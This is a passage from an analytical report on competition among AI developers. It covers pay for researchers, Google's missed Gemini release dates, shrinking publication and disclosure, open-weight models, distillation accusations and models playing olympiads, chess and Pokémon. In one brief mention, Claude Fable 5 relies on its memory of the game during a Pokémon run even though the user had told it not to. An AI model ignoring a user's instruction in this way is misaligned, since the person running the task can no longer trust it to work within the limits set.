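Companies also competed for the small number of people who know how to train the largest models. In June 2025 Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. The same month Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Several OpenAI researchers joined the laboratory within weeks.

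Such offers make more sense when compared with spending on equipment. Meta spent $72 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025. If a researcher's decisions made only a third of what it bought 1 percent more useful, the gain would be worth about $240 million. The more a company spends on chips, the more it can afford to pay the person who decides how to use them, so competition over computing power raises salaries.

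In the short run, bidding for researchers mostly moves them between firms. Noam Shazeer's career is an extreme example. He left Google in 2021, and in 2024 Google agreed to pay about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, largely to get him back, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. He helped lead the development of Gemini, then left for OpenAI in June 2026. His moves did not increase the number of researchers in the field, although he presumably took useful knowledge to each employer.

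A researcher's move to another firm can still affect the pace of research. It can speed up work if the researcher gets more computing power or a better project, or brings methods that the new employer lacked, but it can also slow a half-finished project that loses the person who understood it. High pay should also enlarge the field over several years by attracting students and people from physics or finance. They would arrive too late to help with next year's model, and there is no good estimate of how much they would add to research.

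Employers also pay heavily to keep their staff. An engineer at Google DeepMind told Nolan about large retention bonuses and an earlier pay rise when Meta was making aggressive offers. Staff left because they were frustrated at being behind, and because OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public. A wide lead therefore makes recruiting easier, which helps the leader stay ahead, and a company in trouble may lose the people it needs to recover.

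### Google's missed dates in 2026

In 2026 Google had strong rivals and plenty of money, and it should have moved very quickly if these were enough to speed up research. It relied less on debt than the other large cloud companies to pay for its data centres, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, and Hassabis said that his laboratory felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money.

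In May Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its annual developer conference and promised to release it in June. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July. Nolan, reporting on the laboratory in August, counted three missed deadlines. Google's best available model then ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and one or two Chinese companies on the index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Google later dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). A training run for such a model can cost up to $400 million, according to an analyst's estimate in Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*.

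Three engineers blamed the delays on Google's priorities. One of them said that in the summer of 2025 Google was concentrating on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals were improving at coding and at agents that carry out long tasks. Google won at chat, where Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI enough that it declared a code red. But coding and agents had become the most valuable uses of the models, and by the time Google's managers noticed, they had lost several months. OpenAI made a similar but less serious mistake that winter.

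Google's size made it harder to catch up. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* summarised interviews with current and former employees, who described many layers of approval and overlapping coding projects at DeepMind, the cloud business and the Android team. Engineers also competed with one another for computing power, even though Alphabet was spending more on it than ever. Former employees said Google had at first restricted the use of Gemini for writing software, which limited early experiments, according to Digital Trends' *Google’s next Gemini upgrade might not arrive as soon as expected*. In June, Google changed the training data to improve the model's coding, but was disappointed with the results.

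Rivalry did make people work harder. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time "because it is a race", and said that constant pressure usually fails because people burn out. The patent-race models assume a firm can increase its research effort whenever a rival gets close, but an exhausted team cannot do much more, and some of its members may leave. Google disputed parts of Nolan's account, pointing to researchers who had spoken publicly of their excitement about the work. The account relies on three current employees and one former one. It is good evidence that some staff were burning out, but gives little indication of how much this delayed the model.

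Rivals may also have delayed the release by raising the standard the model had to meet. A model better than anything Google sold could still have looked poor beside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and an embarrassing launch would have hurt Google more than another missed date. If so, competition held back a product that a monopolist would have released in June. No public document confirms this, but it fits Google's decision to keep working on the model's coding ability and then abandon the model for the next generation.

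### Gemini 4

The setback did not last. Google announced its next flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and made it generally available on 13 October. According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, it matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index at 60 percent of the cost per task, with an introductory discount. In Google's own figures, it still trailed rivals on two of four coding tests. Before the launch, some employees had told Bloomberg that Gemini 4 did worse in daily programming than its scores suggested and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were improving faster. Google denied this, and other employees thought the company had caught up.

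By 18 November Google had released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. The fourth, Neon, scored 61 on the index and came third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon scored only one point more than Carbon, another of the four, so the rapid releases widened the choice of price and speed more than they raised capability. Weak coding had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, but Neon scored 59 on coding in Google's own programming tool, about level with the 58 that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored in Anthropic's.

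Google had therefore gone from clearly behind to roughly level in about three months. The change of leadership in August came too late to explain most of the recovery, because Google had already begun training Gemini 4 by then. Mathur reported that Kavukcuoglu attributed the recent gains to AI systems that help to build their successors, although Google had said in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. Pressure from rivals probably made coding a priority at Google during 2026, but the same pressure had existed throughout the spring and summer, when Google released no new flagship model.

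## What firms publish and what they keep secret, 2015 to 2026

The chatbots that alarmed Google in 2022 used a method that Google itself had published. In June 2017, eight of its researchers described the transformer, a neural network design that relates all the words in a passage to one another at once instead of reading them in order. A year later, OpenAI used it to build the first GPT. If Google had kept the design secret, OpenAI would have had to find something comparable on its own. The effect of competition on the pace of progress therefore depends partly on how much rival firms share, and after 2020 the leading firms shared much less.

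### Why a company gives its research away

A company that publishes a method helps its competitors, so it needs to gain something in return. Recruiting is the best documented gain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, pointed out that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers and conference talks build their reputation with future employers. This probably matters most to talented young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing their ability. OpenAI's leaders reasoned the same way. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruiting in the meantime, but that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. OpenAI published the email in 2024.

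Bostrom added that companies do original research partly so that they can keep understanding and using what others discover. Copying takes time and effort, so an inventor keeps a head start even after publishing. A company can also profit from a free idea if it sells something the idea makes more valuable. In 2015, Google gave away TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, and it rents out computers on which people run such software. If a free tool becomes a standard, outsiders improve it at their own expense and new employees already know how to use it. Giving away something the leader sells can also help a company that is behind, because it lowers the price the leader can charge.

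Most of these gains shrink once research leads directly to a product. DeepMind's papers on Go cost Google almost no revenue, because there was little money in Go programs. But a competitor that copies a method for training chatbots can take paying customers. A company that offers researchers millions of dollars also has less need to attract them with the freedom to publish.

### From open tools to the GPT-4 report

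When laboratories were building game-playing systems, they gave away research tools as well as results. In April 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a collection of games and control problems with a common interface, so researchers could try one learning program on all of them. DeepMind followed in December with DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional mazes and puzzles. Its 2017 StarCraft II environment came with a large collection of recorded human games. In July 2017 OpenAI published PPO, the learning algorithm it later used to train OpenAI Five.

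The laboratories usually published their methods and test problems but kept their best trained systems private. A competitor could use the method but had to pay for its own training, as Facebook did when it rebuilt AlphaGo Zero as ELF OpenGo. OpenAI withheld more and more of its work on language models over time.

| Release | What the developer published | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Method | Code and trained networks |
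| Transformer, 2017 | Method and code | Little |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Method and a small version | The largest version, for nine months |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Method, size, training compute and sources of data | Trained model |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Test scores and safety tests | Size, design, training compute, data and method |

OpenAI said it disclosed so little about GPT-4 because of competition and the safety implications of large models. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected this to change. His statement is fairly strong evidence that competition mattered, since safety would have been the more flattering explanation. He also said OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so freely in earlier years, because openly sharing the methods for extremely powerful AI would be unwise. FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research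 releases as competition heats up* mentions legal risk as another possible motive, since companies that train on copyrighted material may face claims.

### DeepMind's embargo

Google restricted publication of its research soon after ChatGPT appeared. In February 2023 Jeff Dean told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a *Washington Post* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. His staff had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Under the new rule, researchers could publish a finding only after Google had used it in its products. Google made the change partly because it was concerned that its own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT, according to FOX Business.

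In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its limits on publishing research. The story, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), drew on interviews with seven current and former researchers. DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could use, or results that made Gemini look worse than other models. One current researcher said they could not imagine Google publishing the transformer paper now. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing competitive interests, according to Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

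The transformer gives a rough idea of how much such rules could slow progress. OpenAI announced the first GPT twelve months after Google's paper, so a six-month embargo in 2017 might have delayed GPT by up to six months. It is harder to say what would have happened if Google had never published. The transformer's central mechanism, attention, came from a 2014 paper by researchers in Germany and Montreal, and other groups were working on similar designs. Someone else would probably have found a comparable method within a few years, just as two groups had independently applied neural networks to Go in the same month.

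Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, predicted in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that the rules would slow progress. She doubted that DeepMind would still release a system as valuable as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The reported embargo covered generative AI, so it may not have applied to work like AlphaFold. But DeepMind had already published AlphaFold 3 without its code in May 2024, and took six months to release the code to academics.

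### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, measures how much companies across the industry disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked which of 100 pieces of information each of 13 companies disclosed about its main model, such as the sources of its training data, the compute used in training and how people use the model. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers searched for the information on the other six.

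The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The real decline in 2025 was smaller than these averages suggest, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions, made several of them stricter, and added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), and xAI and the image company Midjourney (14 each). Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

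Even so, all the leading American developers scored in both years disclosed less by this measure. Google lost 6 points, Anthropic 5, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent to 30 percent, and neither Google nor OpenAI earned any points for basic information about its model, such as size and design. Some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. For example, the Israeli company AI21 Labs gave its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

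Competition cannot be the whole explanation, because IBM faces plenty of it and scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. Wan and colleagues concluded that the scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency. Many of the index's questions, such as those about energy use, also cover information that would hardly help a competitor. Details of training data and compute would help one, however, and these are among the subjects companies disclose least about.

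Universities can no longer make up for much of what companies withhold. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry built 96 percent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Academics still write most of the papers, but they cannot afford to repeat the largest experiments and publish the results.

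### How much secret methods are worth

How much a competitor loses through secrecy depends on how much of a model's quality comes from methods that only its developer knows. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to divide each model's performance on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, into four parts:

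- the effect of training compute;
- the effect of the release period, which represents progress shared by all developers;
- the effect of the developer, which represents its proprietary methods;
- a remainder specific to the model.

For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, while shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of only 7.5. The 5,000 figure is uncertain because it depends on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has never published. If it is roughly right, secret methods did little to keep a company with enough chips from reaching the frontier.

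Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Mertens and colleagues counted the use of stronger "teacher" models among a developer's proprietary advantages. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models had written, so some of its measured advantage came from OpenAI rather than from its own secret methods.

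### Researchers leaving DeepMind

If researchers value the freedom to publish, restricting it should make them more likely to leave. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Its share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26.

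Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules had weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. This is plausible, but much else changed over the same three years. Staff also left because of competitors' offers and frustration at being behind, and one former engineer complained to Nolan that people who had joined a research laboratory were suddenly asked to build products for Google. Those people might have left even if they had been free to publish everything.

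Where the leavers went is evidence against wanting to publish as their main reason for leaving. Of those who left in the year before Zeki compiled its data, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. All three firms scored in the same middle group as Google on the transparency index, so few people can have joined them to publish freely about their best models. This motive is more plausible for researchers who founded their own companies, such as David Silver, because founders can decide what to work on and what to publish.

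A better test would compare researchers whose papers fell under the embargo with those whose papers did not. Zeki's figures allow only a crude version. Specialists in language models and in models that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2 percent of leavers but 15.6 percent of joiners. They presumably wrote many of the papers that DeepMind held back, but they are also the people competitors most want to hire.

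If the embargo drove some researchers away, it partly defeated its purpose. A researcher who moves to Anthropic cannot legally take documents but still remembers which experiments failed, information that a published paper would probably have left out.

### Why followers open what leaders close

While Google and OpenAI were publishing less, other companies gave away whole models. Meta began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 appeared four months after OpenAI announced o1, its first model to work this way (Understanding AI, *The best Chinese open-weight models*). R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and science, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $60 for o1-preview (Taboga, 2026,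 *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Many Chinese companies followed with open models. OpenAI released two in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but kept its best models closed.

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at the time. It came third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

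A company that is behind gives up less by releasing its weights, since customers who can buy a better model would not pay much for its model. It may also lack the machines to serve customers itself. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of announcing K3 because it could not meet demand. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, attributed China's open releases partly to this shortage of machines, which he saw as an unintended result of American limits on chip exports (The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). Open weights also help Chinese companies win customers who don't want to send their data to China, because those customers can run the model on their own machines.

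Some companies earn money when people use free models. Alibaba charges customers to run its Qwen models on its cloud, and developers have published more than 150,000 modified versions of them, according to Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on. But the Chinese laboratories' motives for releasing free models are uncertain. "We honestly don't know why", the Meta researcher Ravid Shwartz Ziv wrote in a comment quoted in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*.

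If companies open their models mainly because they are behind, they should close them as they catch up. There are signs of this at Alibaba, which kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed in 2025, and at Meta, which released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights. K3 fits less well, since Moonshot opened it even though it was close to the frontier and priced accordingly.

Xu and colleagues show that a leader's best choice can depend on how much its customer learns that is specific to its AI model. In their mathematical analysis, a developer supplies a company that builds applications, and a competitor arrives later. Openness makes the developer's model easier to use now, but also makes it easier for the customer to switch later. When the customer learns little that is specific to the model, the developer opens it fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. When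 the customer learns more, the developer restricts openness to keep its business. When the customer learns so much that it is reluctant to switch anyway, the developer can cut its fee and become more open again.

### How far behind the open models are

HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes how Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who writes about language models, measured the lag between open and closed models. He used a fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index so that scores for old and new models would be comparable. For each open-weight model, he looked for the earliest publicly available closed model with at least the same score and counted the days between the two releases.

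| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and by then it was 93 days behind.

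Other estimates are somewhat longer. On Epoch AI's index, the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, though in October Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In the summer, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably closer to what users experience.

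These estimates differ on whether the lag is shrinking. The British figures suggest it is, but in Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 was almost as close to the frontier in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in 2026.

Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the same lag also leaves open models further behind in capability when the frontier is moving faster. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that closed models could handle tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours, and that this length doubled every 5.5 months. It put open models 4.4 months behind (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). At that rate, open models could handle tasks of about five to seven hours. If the length doubled every two months instead, the same lag would limit them to tasks of two or three hours.

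### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

Share prices give some evidence of whether open models reduce the reward for building the best model. Taboga compared prices around the releases of R1 and K3.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
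| MiniMax (Chinese laboratory) | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai (Chinese laboratory) | no data | −35.1% |

The American market overall fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek had reported that training R1's base model cost only about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, so investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. Moonshot made no such claim about K3, which cost only 29 percent less than OpenAI's best model to run through a standard set of tests. Taboga interpreted the later losses as a reaction to another capable supplier. The new competition was worst for laboratories that sold similar models and had no large cloud business, app or customer base.

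He did not treat these figures as effects of the releases. Companies were reporting their earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chip companies, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Three or four days of price data are not enough to separate these causes.

Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch easily between models, the share of use going to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 percent in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026. But total use grew so much that these models still processed nearly forty times as much text as before. Open models had taken much of the growth in use by September 2025, but closed models earned 96 percent of the money spent on models on OpenRouter between May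 and September that year, according to Linux Foundation figures cited by Tom's Hardware.

### Distillation

Competitors can learn from a company's product even when the company keeps its methods secret. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, but the rule is hard to enforce.

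In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and made their development significantly faster and cheaper. They also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out the true cost of the data it had obtained through distillation (Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026)). According to Engadget's *US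 authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, the agencies said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable to train K3.

A spokesman for the Chinese embassy, Liu Chang, called the accusations a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry. The six companies did not immediately comment, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). In 2025, DeepSeek told reviewers for *Nature* that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its base model had been trained on web pages that contained AI-written text. American companies also train models on their competitors' output. In the lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used output from OpenAI's models in this way.

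Distillation probably doesn't explain most of the Chinese companies' progress. According to The Decoder, Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain K3's results. Mowshowitz thought it was clearly part of the explanation but not close to all of it, and pointed to K3's unusual size.

Taboga gives a technical reason why copying should work less well on long tasks. Suppose a copied model has a small chance *ε* of departing from its teacher's behaviour at each step. Over *T* independent steps, it departs at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵀ. If *ε* is 1 percent, this probability is about 10 percent over 10 steps and 63 percent over 100. A model trained by reinforcement learning has practised recovering from its own mistakes, but a model that has only seen its teacher's successful work has not. A follower can therefore save time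 with distillation, but still needs its own reinforcement learning to do long tasks well.

Companies can make distillation harder by showing only a summary of a model's written reasoning. The agencies also advised them to alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A company could prevent distillation completely only if it stopped selling the model. That would protect its methods, but the company would lose the revenue that pays for the next model.

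### The effect on pace

Secrecy slows research most when an advance needs several discoveries. Suppose a new kind of model needs four, and a laboratory has an even chance of making each one within two years. If two such laboratories keep everything secret, the chance that at least one of them makes all four is about 12 percent. If they share their discoveries, only one laboratory needs to make each one, and the chance that they have all four rises to about 32 percent.

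However, a company that cannot keep its discoveries secret may spend less on research. In the example, sharing still leads to faster progress unless weaker incentives cut each laboratory's chance of making a given discovery from 50 percent to below about 36 percent. That would be a large cut, but the example exaggerates the benefit of openness, because even secretive laboratories learn from each other's products and former employees.

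Bostrom found no general answer to which effect is stronger. A rule that pushes every developer toward openness lowers the reward for everyone and could slow research. A single laboratory that chooses to be more open than its commercial interest requires has less effect on other developers' incentives, so he thought it would probably speed research up, especially if it shared theory or ways of working instead of a finished product. Even this is uncertain, because in some economic models free research displaces a larger amount of commercial research.

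Openness also changes who can compete. If every developer must make all the discoveries itself, bigger ones have a large advantage. In the same example, a laboratory with a 75 percent chance of each discovery would make all four about five times as often as one with a 50 percent chance. Bostrom expected openness to reduce this advantage and leave developers differing mainly in compute and data, so more of them would be close to the frontier. Harris and Vickers's models suggest that a leader works harder when its rivals are close, although Aghion and colleagues' results suggest that very strong competition can discourage the companies that are behind.

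The leading companies have so far responded to open models by spending more. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that they can afford to because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and customers pay for these before open models catch up. Open models trail by about four months, so a leader has only that long to charge for a new ability before a free model matches it. This lowers the reward for each advance, but it also penalises a leader that waits. Anthropic released a stronger model within days of K3's launch, and the four largest technology companies spent much more on equipment and buildings in 2025, the year R1 appeared, than in 2024. R1 may have reduced spending below what it would otherwise have been, but if so, growing demand and the fear of falling behind more than made up for it.

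## General models compete at games and olympiads, 2025 and 2026

Between 2016 and 2019, a company that wanted to win at a game had to build a system for that game and train it for weeks or months. By 2025, it could prompt a general model to play. Contests became much cheaper to enter, and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used them to promote their models.

A contest of this kind speeds up research mainly if it changes what companies train their models to do. No public document shows that any contest in 2025 or 2026 changed a company's research priorities. The closest evidence concerns ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests whose designers suspect that developers trained their models on many similar puzzles.

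### Two gold medals in July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students get nine hours over two days to solve six hard problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model solve five of the six, enough for a gold medal. About 10 percent of the human competitors won gold, according to Davies (2025).

OpenAI published its result first, on Saturday 19 July. It had not entered the competition, but had run its own test of its model on the problems. Google had entered officially, and announced its result, which the organisers certified, on Monday 21 July (Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025)).

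The companies disagreed about whether OpenAI should have waited to announce its result. Harmonic, another AI company that took part, wrote that the Olympiad's board had asked participating companies to hold their results until 28 July. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that OpenAI had not been in touch with the board, and that one organiser had asked it only to wait until after the closing ceremony, which it did. A coordinator disputed this and said OpenAI had announced too early, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* places the announcement after the ceremony but before the party. DeepMind had prepared its own announcement for the agreed date, but the rivalry led it to publish about a week early, after OpenAI had. The companies were competing for publicity over work they had already done, as Facebook and DeepMind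 had in January 2016, when Zuckerberg posted about Facebook's Go research hours before DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

The methods changed more than the scores between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 DeepMind won a silver medal with two systems built for mathematics. People had to translate the problems into formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 a single Gemini model read the problems in English and finished within the time limit, which the programmer Simon Willison found much more impressive. OpenAI also described its model as general and not built for the Olympiad. Both laboratories wanted better general reasoning for other uses, including coding, so the contest probably did little to cause this change.

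It may have influenced preparation somewhat, however. DeepMind said it had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions, a small effort compared with building AlphaProof, one of the 2024 systems. The companies had more to gain in recruitment, since many AI researchers entered mathematics competitions when young and follow these results (BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*).

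### Chess, poker and Werewolf

In August 2025 Google opened Game Arena, a public site where general models play one another. It runs on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions that Google owns. Game Arena began with a knockout chess tournament between eight models, in which OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 four games to none in the final.

The knockout was mainly entertainment. Ramel (2025) reports in *Google's Kaggle Game Arena AI Models Hold Chess Tourney to Evaluate Performance* that, for the actual rankings, every model plays every other more than a hundred times. Playing more games makes the rankings more reliable. If one model wins 60 percent of its games against another and they never draw, the weaker model would still win a four-game match about 18 percent of the time, but would come out ahead over 100 games only about 2 percent of the time.

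*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced two more games, poker and Werewolf, on 2 February 2026. In poker, a model has to estimate risk without seeing its opponent's cards. Werewolf is a conversation game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly on the other side. At the time, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all the rankings (The Decoder, *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*). Google was therefore running a contest that its own models were winning, although they had not won the first tournament.

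There is no sign that Game Arena changed how any firm trained its models. During the chess tournament, Musk wrote that xAI had spent almost no effort on chess. He had a reason to make Grok's success look effortless, but the remark is believable. Ordinary chess programs play far better than any of these models did, and few customers would pay for a chatbot that plays chess.

### Pokémon and the software around a model

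In February 2025, Anthropic publicized how well Claude was playing *Pokémon Red*, a children's adventure game from 1996. A player explores towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, and must win eight badges before the final battles. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, streamed Claude's attempt live, and independent programmers soon set up similar streams for other companies' models.

| Date | Model | Game | Result |
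|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Finished in 406 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | Finished in 6,470 steps |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Finished |
| By July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Finished using only screenshots |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | FireRed | Finished using only screenshots |

*Red* and *Blue* are nearly identical, and *FireRed* is a later remake. These results are hard to compare because a model needs supporting software, called a harness, to show it the screen and press the buttons, and some harnesses help more than others. Some also give the model a map, mark the squares it can walk on, or find a route for it. A long game produces more text than a model can take in at once, so a harness also needs some form of memory, such as notes that the model writes for itself.

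Differences in harness may explain most of Gemini's lead over Claude at Pokémon. Gemini finished the game twelve months before Claude, but in 2025 its harness gave it more detailed labels on the screen and a map in text. This was a significant advantage because neither model could read the game's pictures well, though Claude arguably had the better tool for walking to a chosen place (*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*). After people criticised this arrangement, Gemini finished the game again with progressively less help. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* reports that Gemini's run with a harness comparable to Claude's ended around March 2026, only about two months before Claude's. The real gap could be longer, since Gemini might have managed this earlier if someone had tried, or shorter, since Gemini could still write its own programs to find routes.

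Counting steps does not solve the problem, because the number of button presses in a step can vary between harnesses. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze had Claude Fable 5 play *FireRed* from screenshots. It won the first badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40, pressing an average of 3.3 buttons per turn, or about 5,900 in total. If the harness had allowed only one button per turn, the first badge would have taken nearly as many steps as GPT-5 needed for a whole game.

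The runs also partly measured memory of the game. The internet is full of Pokémon guides, and Fable 5 wrote down an errand, including where to go and whom to meet, 141 turns before the game gave it the task, although qingze had told it not to rely on what it remembered. Progress also depended on visual recognition. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both got stuck near the end because they could not recognise the floor switches in a cave, and Opus 4.7 got through largely because it could recognise them.

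The Pokémon runs gave companies something to announce but probably did not change their training much. Google's executives celebrated a run that an outside programmer had organised. Some readers of the post on Claude's victory wondered whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on the game, but others pointed out that its progress had been gradual, and a company that made Pokémon a priority would probably have succeeded in less than fifteen months. Anthropic used the *FireRed* result to promote Fable 5 but did not publish the harness, the number of steps or the cost.

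### ARC-AGI-3

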